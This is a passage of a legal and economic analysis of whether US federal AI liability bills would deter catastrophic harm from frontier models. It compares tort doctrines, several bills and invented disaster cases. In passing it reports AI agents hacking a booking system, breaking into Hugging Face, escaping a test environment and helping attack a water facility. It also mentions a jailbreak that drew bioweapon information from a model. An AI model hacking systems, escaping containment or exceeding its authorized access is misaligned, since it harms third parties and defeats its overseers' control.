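# Whether Federal AI Liability Bills Would Deter Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI

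## How liability is supposed to prevent harm, and why catastrophes are a hard case

AI liability is the law of who pays when an AI system injures someone or causes a loss. In the United States, most of it is still general law that judges developed for cases about cars, medicines and careless neighbors and now have to apply to software. Several bills before Congress would give people clearer rights to sue AI developers. Most of the sponsors were thinking of consumer injuries, harm to children or misuse of personal data. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It is less clear whether the prospect of lawsuits would also deter them from risking a catastrophe, meaning an event with mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

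Liability is meant to compensate victims and deter harm. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes it as a "stick" that does both. The report's alternatives are a "carrot", immunity from suits in return for audits and disclosure, and a "net", a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. For catastrophes, deterrence matters more than compensation, because money paid afterwards may reach few or none of the victims.

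### The basic concepts

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which one private party can sue another. The law professor Gabriel Weil defined it this way on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), giving car accidents, punches, medical malpractice and faulty products as examples.

Torts differ in what the victim has to show. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is liable, but one who was watching the road and could not have stopped usually is not. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused regardless of how careful it was. A demolition company whose explosives crack a neighbor's foundation must pay for the repair even if it took every known precaution.

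Product law borrows from both. A manufacturer can be strictly liable, but the victim usually still has to show a defect, such as a space heater so top-heavy that it tips over and starts a fire. Courts have only begun to decide whether an AI system counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, whose app allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court ruled that the app could be a product and let the claims about its design proceed.

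Compensatory damages cover the claimant's own loss, such as $40,000 in hospital bills and missed wages from a broken leg. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, as when a jury awards another $200,000 because a carmaker hid a known brake fault. Current law reserves them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, Weil said, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory award.

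### Deterrence as a chain

The economic argument for liability starts from externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. If OpenAI sells a product and the customer's use of it hurts a third person, the price does not reflect the injury, and neither the company nor the customer has much financial reason to prevent it. Liability makes the company bear the expected cost of the harm, so the company counts that cost when deciding how careful to be. Officials do not need to know which precautions work. Weil considers this the main advantage of liability over safety rules for AI, since even the leading laboratories do not know how to build safe systems and most of the relevant expertise is inside them.

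But a payment after the fact prevents harm only through a chain of events. Harm has to occur, and a victim has to be able to sue, prove what caused it and win damages that match the loss. The defendant has to be able to pay them. Managers have to foresee all of this, perhaps years in advance, and spend more on safety because of it.

A small case from Australia shows how much the chain takes for granted. A man asked his AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. To sue, that customer would have to find out why the place had gone, work out whether to blame the man, the company that deployed the agent or the developer of the underlying model, and decide that a missed class was worth a lawyer's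 time. Few people would, and a harm over which nobody sues deters nobody. (The choice of defendant is less of an obstacle than it looks. In most states, Weil said, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the companies responsible, which can then recover the others' shares from them.)

When the chain does work, it can produce the right amount of care. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for other businesses. A malfunction would destroy the records of a supplier that never bought the software, costing the supplier $2 million. The company can do nothing, test every update before release, or do that testing and also pay people to watch the agent around the clock. The figures here are invented, and all are per year.

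| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Chance of malfunction | Expected harm to supplier | Precaution plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing | $50,000 | 4% | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Testing and constant watch | $150,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $190,000 |

A company that never pays for the damage considers only the cost of the precaution, so it does nothing. If it must pay for all the damage, it compares the totals in the last column and chooses testing, which also costs the company and the supplier the least in total. It does not choose the constant watch, because that would cost another $100,000 to prevent $40,000 of expected harm. In this theory, liability is meant to make a company take the precaution that is worth its cost, which is often less than the most it could do.

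Negligence would lead the company to the same choice. A court that weighed costs in this way would find it unreasonable to skip the testing but reasonable to skip the watch, so a company that tested would owe nothing for the malfunctions that still happened. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the remaining $80,000 a year. This difference affects whether the company sells the agent at all, because the agent would have to earn $50,000 a year above its other costs to be worth selling under negligence, and $130,000 under strict liability. For frontier models, the equivalent decision is whether to release now or later, and Weil wants the law to influence it. He thinks a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance that a release would cause human extinction should wait six months for better safety tools.

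Using the same figures, suppose the company is strictly liable but suppliers recover only part of their losses, because some never sue and others cannot prove their case. If the average recovery falls below about 42 cents on the dollar, testing costs the company more than it saves in damages, and a company that cares only about money stops testing.

Liability could fail to prevent a catastrophe at almost any step. The first harm of its kind may be the catastrophe itself, with no earlier lawsuit to learn from. The victims may be dead, or the courts may no longer function. Causation is harder to prove when a terrorist used the model or when several companies were involved. Damages may fall short of the loss, since tort awards tend to value a death at less than regulators do. The company may be judgment-proof, meaning its assets and insurance cannot cover what a court could award. Managers also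 act on their own estimate of the danger, so those who believe a disaster is nearly impossible will spend almost nothing to avoid liability for one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The most specific numerical threshold in the current federal debate comes from a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presented to lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026. It would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Bloomberg account in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* specifies that only serious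 injuries count toward the 50. The wording follows California's AI laws, including the frontier-model statute SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which cites Politico.

This threshold determines when officials may stop a model, not who owes damages to whom. Other proposals also treat catastrophe and compensation as separate subjects. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft to make suits against developers easier on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks. State legislators have made a similar distinction. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a state bill that covers "critical harms", including mass casualties, billion-dollar damage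 and autonomous criminal behavior. The civil penalty for a first violation would be at most $10 million, which is one percent of a billion-dollar loss.

A large company could still pay for a catastrophe at the threshold. US regulators value a life at around $10 million, a figure mentioned in the AXRP interview, so 51 deaths would amount to about $510 million. Weil put the ceiling of existing insurance policies at about $10 billion, equivalent to 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would amount to $10 trillion, which no company or insurer could cover, and the developer would go bankrupt with most of the damage unpaid.

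The word "catastrophe" covers two different problems. The first is the large disaster that courts can still compensate, with losses from around $1 billion up to the limit of the defendant's assets and insurance. That limit varies by company, so victims of a $20 billion accident might recover everything from one of the largest technology companies but very little from a young laboratory. The second is the uncompensable loss, for which no court award could ever be paid or collected. Weil calls such losses "practically non-compensable" and includes human extinction, disruption so severe that the legal system stops working, and losses too big for anyone to insure. Ordinary damages may be enough to deter compensable disasters if the other conditions for deterrence are met, but they cannot be enough to deter uncompensable ones, because the company would never have to pay them.

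### Why the question is live in late 2026

Senior figures in the Trump administration have argued for months that liability makes new safety rules unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes the same view of existing liability law. He called the fear of AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. At the end of September, the White House issued an executive order and announced an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence'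 executive order and industry accord*).

Bessent has applied the argument to human extinction. After a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10%, Bessent accused the laboratories of issuing such warnings while asking the government for a "liability shield". "They can slow down any time they want to," he said (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He has a point about the shield, because immunity would remove whatever deterrence the law now provides. But extinction is a poor example for his larger claim, because nobody would be left to sue. Liability could deter a developer from risking extinction only through suits over smaller harms.

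The administration has also been less consistent than these statements suggest. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran 2026) notes that the administration's National Policy Framework of March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. That would exempt developers in one of the likelier routes to a catastrophe, in which a criminal or terrorist misuses a model. On October 9 the new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Five weeks later, the same task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report incidents voluntarily, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software vendor Emergent. That advice concerned action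 by agencies, not private lawsuits.

Criminal law adds little pressure on developers who are merely careless. The Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on December 3 for prosecutors assessing how companies control their AI systems. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and that unplanned behavior by an AI system is not in itself a crime under it. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, which leaves mere carelessness mostly to the civil courts.

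Whether civil courts can deter harm from AI agents is disputed. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts think existing cybersecurity and product liability law may not be strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who pays for what a rogue agent does or how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a program acted on its own. This gap became pressing after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Some members of Congress want to close such gaps by statute. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for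 new AI regulation at a September 30 hearing, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Other scholars expect more from existing law. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Calo still thinks negligence suits can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as they have in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University doubts that many claims will fail because AI systems are opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court can infer fault from that alone, without the car's internal data.

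## What the federal bills would reach if a catastrophe happened

The most detailed liability bill in Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules adapted from product liability law. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, emphasizes protecting children online.

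Still, the definitions are broad, and a court would have to apply them to whatever happened. Four invented cases show how far they reach:

- A terrorist uses a publicly released model to solve problems in growing a virus, and 3,000 people die.
- A developer tests agents inside the company. They break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and cut off a regional electric utility for a week in winter.
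- A foreign state steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and uses the model to shut down hospitals.
- A developer loses control of a system altogether, and the loss is uncompensable.

### A terrorist uses a released model

The 3,000 deaths would clearly count as harm. The U.S. Senate text covers death, illness, property damage, financial injury and emotional distress, with no upper limit. Its strict liability applies even if the victim never dealt with the developer. At $10 million a life, the claims would come to $30 billion.

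The families could sue in two main ways. They could argue that the developer designed the model negligently, or they could use the strict liability clause, which applies even to a developer that "exercised all possible care". They would still have to show a defect that made the model unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Because that wording covers foreseeable misuse, the developer could not win merely by pointing out that terrorism is a misuse.

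The developer also could not easily argue that it never meant to teach the model virology, because the bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, along with the choice of training data and the testing. This definition suits frontier models, which often gain abilities in training that nobody planned.

In a design claim, the families would also have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided it. They might be able to prove both. Frontier developers already test their models for help with biological weapons, so they would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The alternative design might be a model trained without certain virology papers, or one with a stricter filter that a competitor was already using.

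The case is harder if nobody knew how to make the model safe. The best precaution would then have been to delay release, which is not an alternative design. The families would have to persuade the court that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which excuses them from proving an alternative. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define the term. It is therefore uncertain whether the bill would influence when developers release a model, which is the decision Weil most wants liability to affect.

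The families could argue that strict liability requires no alternative design. The clause that requires one refers back to the negligence claim, although its wording ("unreasonably dangerous") matches the strict liability claim. The developer would reply that Congress cannot have meant the requirement to be so easy to avoid.

Timing could also matter, because the bill judges a defect "at the time of sale or distribution". Suppose someone discovers a way around the model's safeguards six months after release, and the developer does not fix it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the families could argue that every new session or update is a fresh distribution, though the text does not settle this. If the developer published the weights for anyone to download, it distributed the model once and can no longer fix the copies.

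Published weights also let users remove the safeguards. A developer is not strictly liable for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Most developers should anticipate tampering by now. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information about terrorist plots and biological weapons.

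### Proving that the model caused the deaths

The families would have to prove their case under the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, which is difficult when a model only improves a terrorist's odds. Suppose an attacker with textbooks and an internet connection has a 10% chance of success, and the model raises it to 15% (both figures are invented). If the attack succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is 5 out of 15, or one in three. On those odds alone, the families would lose. They would win only if the model had more than doubled the attacker's chance, to above 20%. Yet the developer has added five percentage points to the risk of a $30 billion loss, an expected cost of $1.5 billion per attempt, and would pay none of that cost.

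The claim could still succeed with evidence about the particular attack. For example, chat logs might show that the attacker had been stuck on one step for months until the model solved it. The developer may have those logs if the attacker used its own service. But if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no logs, and investigators may never learn which model he used.

The families would also need to show that the developer's failure was a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility. A crime by someone else can break that connection. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the manufacturer of the ammonium nitrate they said was in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1998, partly because the bombers' crime came between the sale and the deaths. After September 11, 2001, however,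 a federal judge let victims sue the airlines and Boeing, because the defendants could have foreseen the danger of a crash after a hijacking.

A frontier developer that filters its model's answers to stop bioterrorism is more like the airlines than the fertilizer company, because it knows about this specific danger and has undertaken to guard against it. This gives developers a reason not to test carefully, since careful testing also produces the best evidence against them. But ignorance would be a weak defense, because the bill applies to foreseeable risks whether or not the developer looked for them.

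The bill helps the families by requiring the developer's failure to be only "a" proximate cause, so the terrorist's crime can be another. Section 302 may take away much of this help. When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use, which seems to include the terrorist. If a jury put 90% of the blame on the terrorist, the developer might owe $3 billion instead of $30 billion. Under the rule that Weil described for most states, the families could collect the full $30 billion from the developer. The bill's sentence about portions of harm also contains the phrase "jointly and severally liable", which normally allows the same full recovery, so a court would have to decide what Congress meant.

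### Agents break out of an internal test

An attack on a utility is plausible. At the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials, according to 葉.

The largest gap in the AI LEAD Act concerns the internal test. The strict liability clause requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and the clause on alternative designs applies at the same moment, so neither clause reaches a model that has never left the company. This is true even though the company can count as a developer before it has sold anything, since the U.S. Senate text defines a developer to include someone who designs a system for "the person's own personal or commercial use".

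It is less clear whether a negligence claim requires a sale. The basic negligence clause requires only a failure to take reasonable care with the design, which includes testing, and does not mention a sale. Victims would also argue that the words about a developer's own use would have very little effect if the bill covered only products sold to others. The developer would answer that any claim about a dangerous design must also satisfy the alternative-design clause, which requires a sale. Both readings are plausible. Victims could point to an earlier model with the same flaw that the company sold, but that sale did not cause the blackout.

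This would matter little for most products, because a toaster that never leaves the factory can't burn down a customer's house. But frontier developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

The utility might also be unable to sue under the bill. Section 101 provides for liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals. Elsewhere the bill mentions individuals and corporations separately, which suggests that "individual" means a human being. The utility might therefore have to rely on state law to recover for its ruined transformers, although a customer whose pipes froze could use the federal law.

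Victims might also never learn what caused the harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the same hearing that current law does not require AI companies to report when hackers compromise their frontier models or hostile forces exploit them, 葉 reported. The AI LEAD Act would not add such a requirement. It would give victims four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which helps only if the cause eventually comes out.

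### A foreign state steals the model

Victims of an attack using the stolen model would be unlikely to recover damages from the state that attacked them, because foreign states are generally immune from suit in American courts. They would instead seek damages from the developer that failed to protect the weights.

Product liability law is a poor fit for the theft of a model. The hospitals' patients would be complaining about the developer's security, while the bill's definition of design covers the model's characteristics, training, testing and auditing. A theft is also not a distribution in any ordinary sense. The patients could argue that the developer had sold access to the same model and that the version it sold was already dangerous. If the thieves retrained the model for sabotage, the developer would blame that modification. A negligence suit under state law, based on poor security,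 looks stronger than a claim under the bill.

The AI LEAD Act might still matter indirectly. A product that violates an "applicable covered product safety statute or administrative regulation" counts as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. If Congress or an agency set security standards for model weights, and a court accepted them as product safety rules, a developer that ignored them would lose much of its defense against the claim that its product was defective. Victims would still have to prove causation, and perhaps that the product was sold.

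### Control is lost and the harm is uncompensable

Nobody could collect damages for this loss, so deterrence depends on earlier suits over smaller harms. When a victim or an attorney general brings such a suit, the court may grant an injunction, the bill's one remedy that does not depend on the company's wealth. An injunction could in principle stop the company from offering or running a dangerous system.

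However, section 301 allows suits only for a "violation" of the earlier sections, and a developer becomes liable under section 101 only after it has harmed someone. A near miss that hurt a few people might be enough for an injunction, but an alarming laboratory test result would not be. The bill therefore offers some protection against a loss of control if minor accidents come first, but almost none otherwise.

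### Who would pay

Suppose the pathogen case ended with a $30 billion award against a developer with $5 billion in assets and insurance. Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act provides for developers that can't pay by extending liability to deployers. If the developer is not in the lawsuit because it is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer. An American startup that sold access to a Chinese model could therefore be liable for harm caused by the Chinese company's design.

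A court must normally dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong, provided the developer can "satisfy any likely judgment". In a catastrophe the developer often could not, so the deployer would stay in the case. It is less certain that the deployer would have to pay, because the stand-in rule applies when the developer is absent from the lawsuit, and a developer that goes bankrupt because it lost is not absent.

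This could improve deterrence where the deployer is a large company. A cloud provider that might inherit a $30 billion claim has reason to inspect the developer's safety work before reselling its model. A small app company would become insolvent too. It could demand repayment from the developer, but it would be liable only because the developer was insolvent. In the internal test and the theft, no commercial customer could take on the developer's liability, because the developer was running the agents itself in the test and the thieves were running the stolen model.

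The U.S. Senate bill does not require anyone to carry insurance or prove that they have funds to cover damages. It also has no separate rules for frontier developers. It defines an AI system as any software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" by computational methods, so a two-person company with a scheduling app would face the same rules as a laboratory training the world's most capable model.

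The remedies are mostly those of an ordinary injury case. Section 301 provides for damages, restitution "or other compensation", legal fees and injunctions. It also allows civil penalties in suits by the US Attorney General but doesn't set an amount. It does not expressly mention punitive damages, so victims who wanted them would probably have to sue under state law.

### What the AI LEAD Act adds to state law

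Victims of all four events could already sue under state tort law. Ohm called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call, though he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to any harm.

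The bill would settle some of this by declaring AI systems to be products, so victims would not have to win that argument state by state. Leake & Andersson trace its liability rules partly to a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, with AI development substituted for manufacturing. One rule lets a court infer a defect without proof of the specific flaw if a defect ordinarily causes that kind of accident. This would help victims of a system whose workings nobody can fully explain, though the defect must again have existed when the developer sold or distributed the system.

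The bill also counts financial injury as harm, whereas state courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. A self-employed baker who lost a week's sales in the blackout, with no damage to her shop, would generally get nothing under state law. Most of the loss from a large cyberattack might be purely financial. If the bill applied to the event at all, and the federal clause worked as written, it could make a developer take a far larger share of the damage into account.

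The bill would also bar developers from using their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct, so a developer releasing a model today already has some reason to consider it, in proportion to the chance that Congress passes it.

Under the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, states could keep or add stronger protections, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary. Federal law would override state law only where the two conflict. For catastrophes, the bill would mostly make it easier to bring and win suits over released products. It would do little to help plaintiffs prove causation or collect from a defendant that cannot pay, and state law is also weak on both.

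### Bills with narrower aims

Most of the other liability bills would not apply to any of the four cases. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and four colleagues announced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to make AI for minors that solicits or produces sexual content, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). Criminal penalties can deter managers who would ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but these penalties cover conduct unrelated to pathogens or power grids.

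The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, by Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, concerns the data that goes into a model. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes a ban on taking copyrighted works for training and a right to sue over it. Blumenthal also wanted companies to be liable for collecting or sharing personal information without express consent. Damages for such violations might make training more expensive, but they would not give a developer a reason to make the finished model safer, because the company would owe the same amount for misused data whether or not the model later helped a terrorist.

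Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, comes closer. It would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), which the law firm sees as a move toward product liability. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) reports that the draft would also preserve the power of state attorneys general to hold developers liable for defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products. The duty of care could cover the pathogen and perhaps the blackout, but the same disputes over foreseeability and cause would remain. The draft would override some state AI rules but allow states to give greater protection.

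Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead give developers immunity from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. The bill would not protect the developer in the pathogen case, because a terrorist is not a professional serving a client. It could protect the developer if a dam failed because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation. The engineer would probably be the main defendant, and few engineers could pay for the damage if a town flooded.

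### Bills about rogue agents

The OpenAI incidents led to proposals that fit the blackout much better. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that companies can be liable when their agents hack. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* calls the bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators argued that liability for makers and users would give AI companies more reason to prevent rogue attacks.

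Under the version that 葉 describes, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The test doesn't require a sale, so it avoids the main weakness of the AI LEAD Act. Knowledge would also be easy to prove after an internal cybersecurity evaluation, because these evaluations are meant to measure an agent's ability to hack. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

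A developer's liability could depend on the standard of fault. Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make companies liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one may have failed to notice it. A developer that believed its test environment was secure might therefore be liable under a negligence standard but not under a recklessness standard. Under either standard, a hacking law would not help the victims of a pathogen unless the attack also involved a hack.

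Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products caused damage, 葉 reported. The threat of prison could deter where damages cannot. A company with $5 billion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $5 billion one, but bankruptcy does not protect its chief executive from prison. The threat still depends on a prosecutor and a court existing after the disaster, and on managers thinking they might be caught being careless, which is less likely if they believe their system is safe.

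LaCasse reports that Ohm proposed going further by letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, and by imposing strict liability for serious injuries or deaths tied to an AI-related cyber incident. Under strict liability, a family whose relative died on a ventilator during the blackout would not have to prove that the test environment was badly built.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released another draft proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Third parties are the right people to protect, since most victims of a catastrophe will be strangers to the AI company. An easier right to sue would help them after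 the blackout, but they still could not collect more than the company has.

### Penalties that do not wait for a disaster

Trahan also introduced a regulatory bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the California Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026. It is the only one of these bills that members of Congress wrote specifically for catastrophes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident.

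The definition applies to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so no sale is required. It includes biological weapons help that is not publicly available, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control. The bill therefore covers all four cases in some form. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

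A developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk lists higher penalties for disobeying an emergency order: up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation was willful. Over a year, a single violation of the transparency and reporting rules could cost up to $365 million, and a single violation of an emergency order up to $3.65 billion.

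These penalties can begin before anyone dies, and officials do not have to prove that the violation caused any harm. But the amounts do not depend on how much harm is at stake. A company at the bottom of the bill's "very large" tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would lose more than a fifth of its average annual revenue if it paid the ordinary penalty for a year. A much richer company might treat the same penalty as a business expense. A company that complies with every rule owes no penalty, even if its model is still dangerous.

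The bill tries to address that last problem through independent verifiers, who would assess whether the anticipated benefits of a very large developer's model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A court weighs benefits and risks in a similar way in a negligence case, but a verifier has the advantage of being able to count losses far beyond what the company could pay. However, the verifier would compare the model's total benefit with its total risk, while a court deciding a negligence claim would consider the missing precaution. In the earlier example, the untested invoice agent caused $200,000 of expected harm a year. If it brought benefits of $500,000, it would pass the verifier's assessment without the $50,000 of testing that was plainly worth buying.

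A frontier model is defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how dangerous it is. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the U.S. House of Representatives text gives them no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation than the threshold, the law will not cover those models.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. The status column gives each bill's latest recorded step. Reports conflict on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. Roll Call and LaCasse described plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had done so. The tracker behind wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection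 Act* lists no action on the personal data bill after its referral to committee.

| Bill | Harm aimed at | Reach in a catastrophe | Remedy | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Injuries from AI products, especially to children and consumers | Misuse of released models, if victims prove cause; doubtful for internal tests and stolen weights | Damages, injunctions, federal civil penalties of unspecified size | Introduced and sent to Senate Judiciary Committee, September 29, 2025 |
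| GUARD Act | Chatbot harm to minors | None of the four cases | Ban and new crimes | Announced October 28, 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Misuse of creative works and personal data | None of the four cases | Private lawsuits | Sent to Senate Judiciary Committee, July 21, 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Foreseeable harm from AI | Possibly the pathogen and the blackout | Liability for breach of duty and defective design | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
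| RISE Act (Lummis) | None; it limits suits over professional use of AI | Could shield a developer when a professional's reliance on AI causes a disaster | Immunity in return for disclosure | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley-Murphy) | Hacking by AI agents | The blackout, including during internal tests | Civil and criminal liability | Announced about October 1, 2026; reports differ on introduction |
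| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Harm by AI agents to third parties | Probably the blackout | Easier lawsuits against developers | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Catastrophic risk | All four cases in some form, before any harm occurs | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking emergency orders | Introduced July 2026 |

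## Economic theory on losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, and none of the liability bills changes that. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this limit affects safety. In his simplest example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because others would bear the remaining $70,000. He also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because the utility could lose no more than $100 million.

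### The model step by step

Suppose a company with assets W spends x on care, and the chance p(x) of an accident that causes loss L falls as x rises. (Shavell used other letters.) Society does best when x + p(x)L, the cost of the precaution plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. The last column of the invoice-agent table shows the same sum. A strictly liable company that cares only about money would also minimize this sum if it could pay for the whole loss. If W is smaller than L, it minimizes x + p(x)W instead.

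The company stops spending on safety when the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. If the harm (L) is ten times what the company can pay (W), another dollar at that point would still prevent almost ten dollars of expected harm. Society would be better off if the company kept spending until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm.

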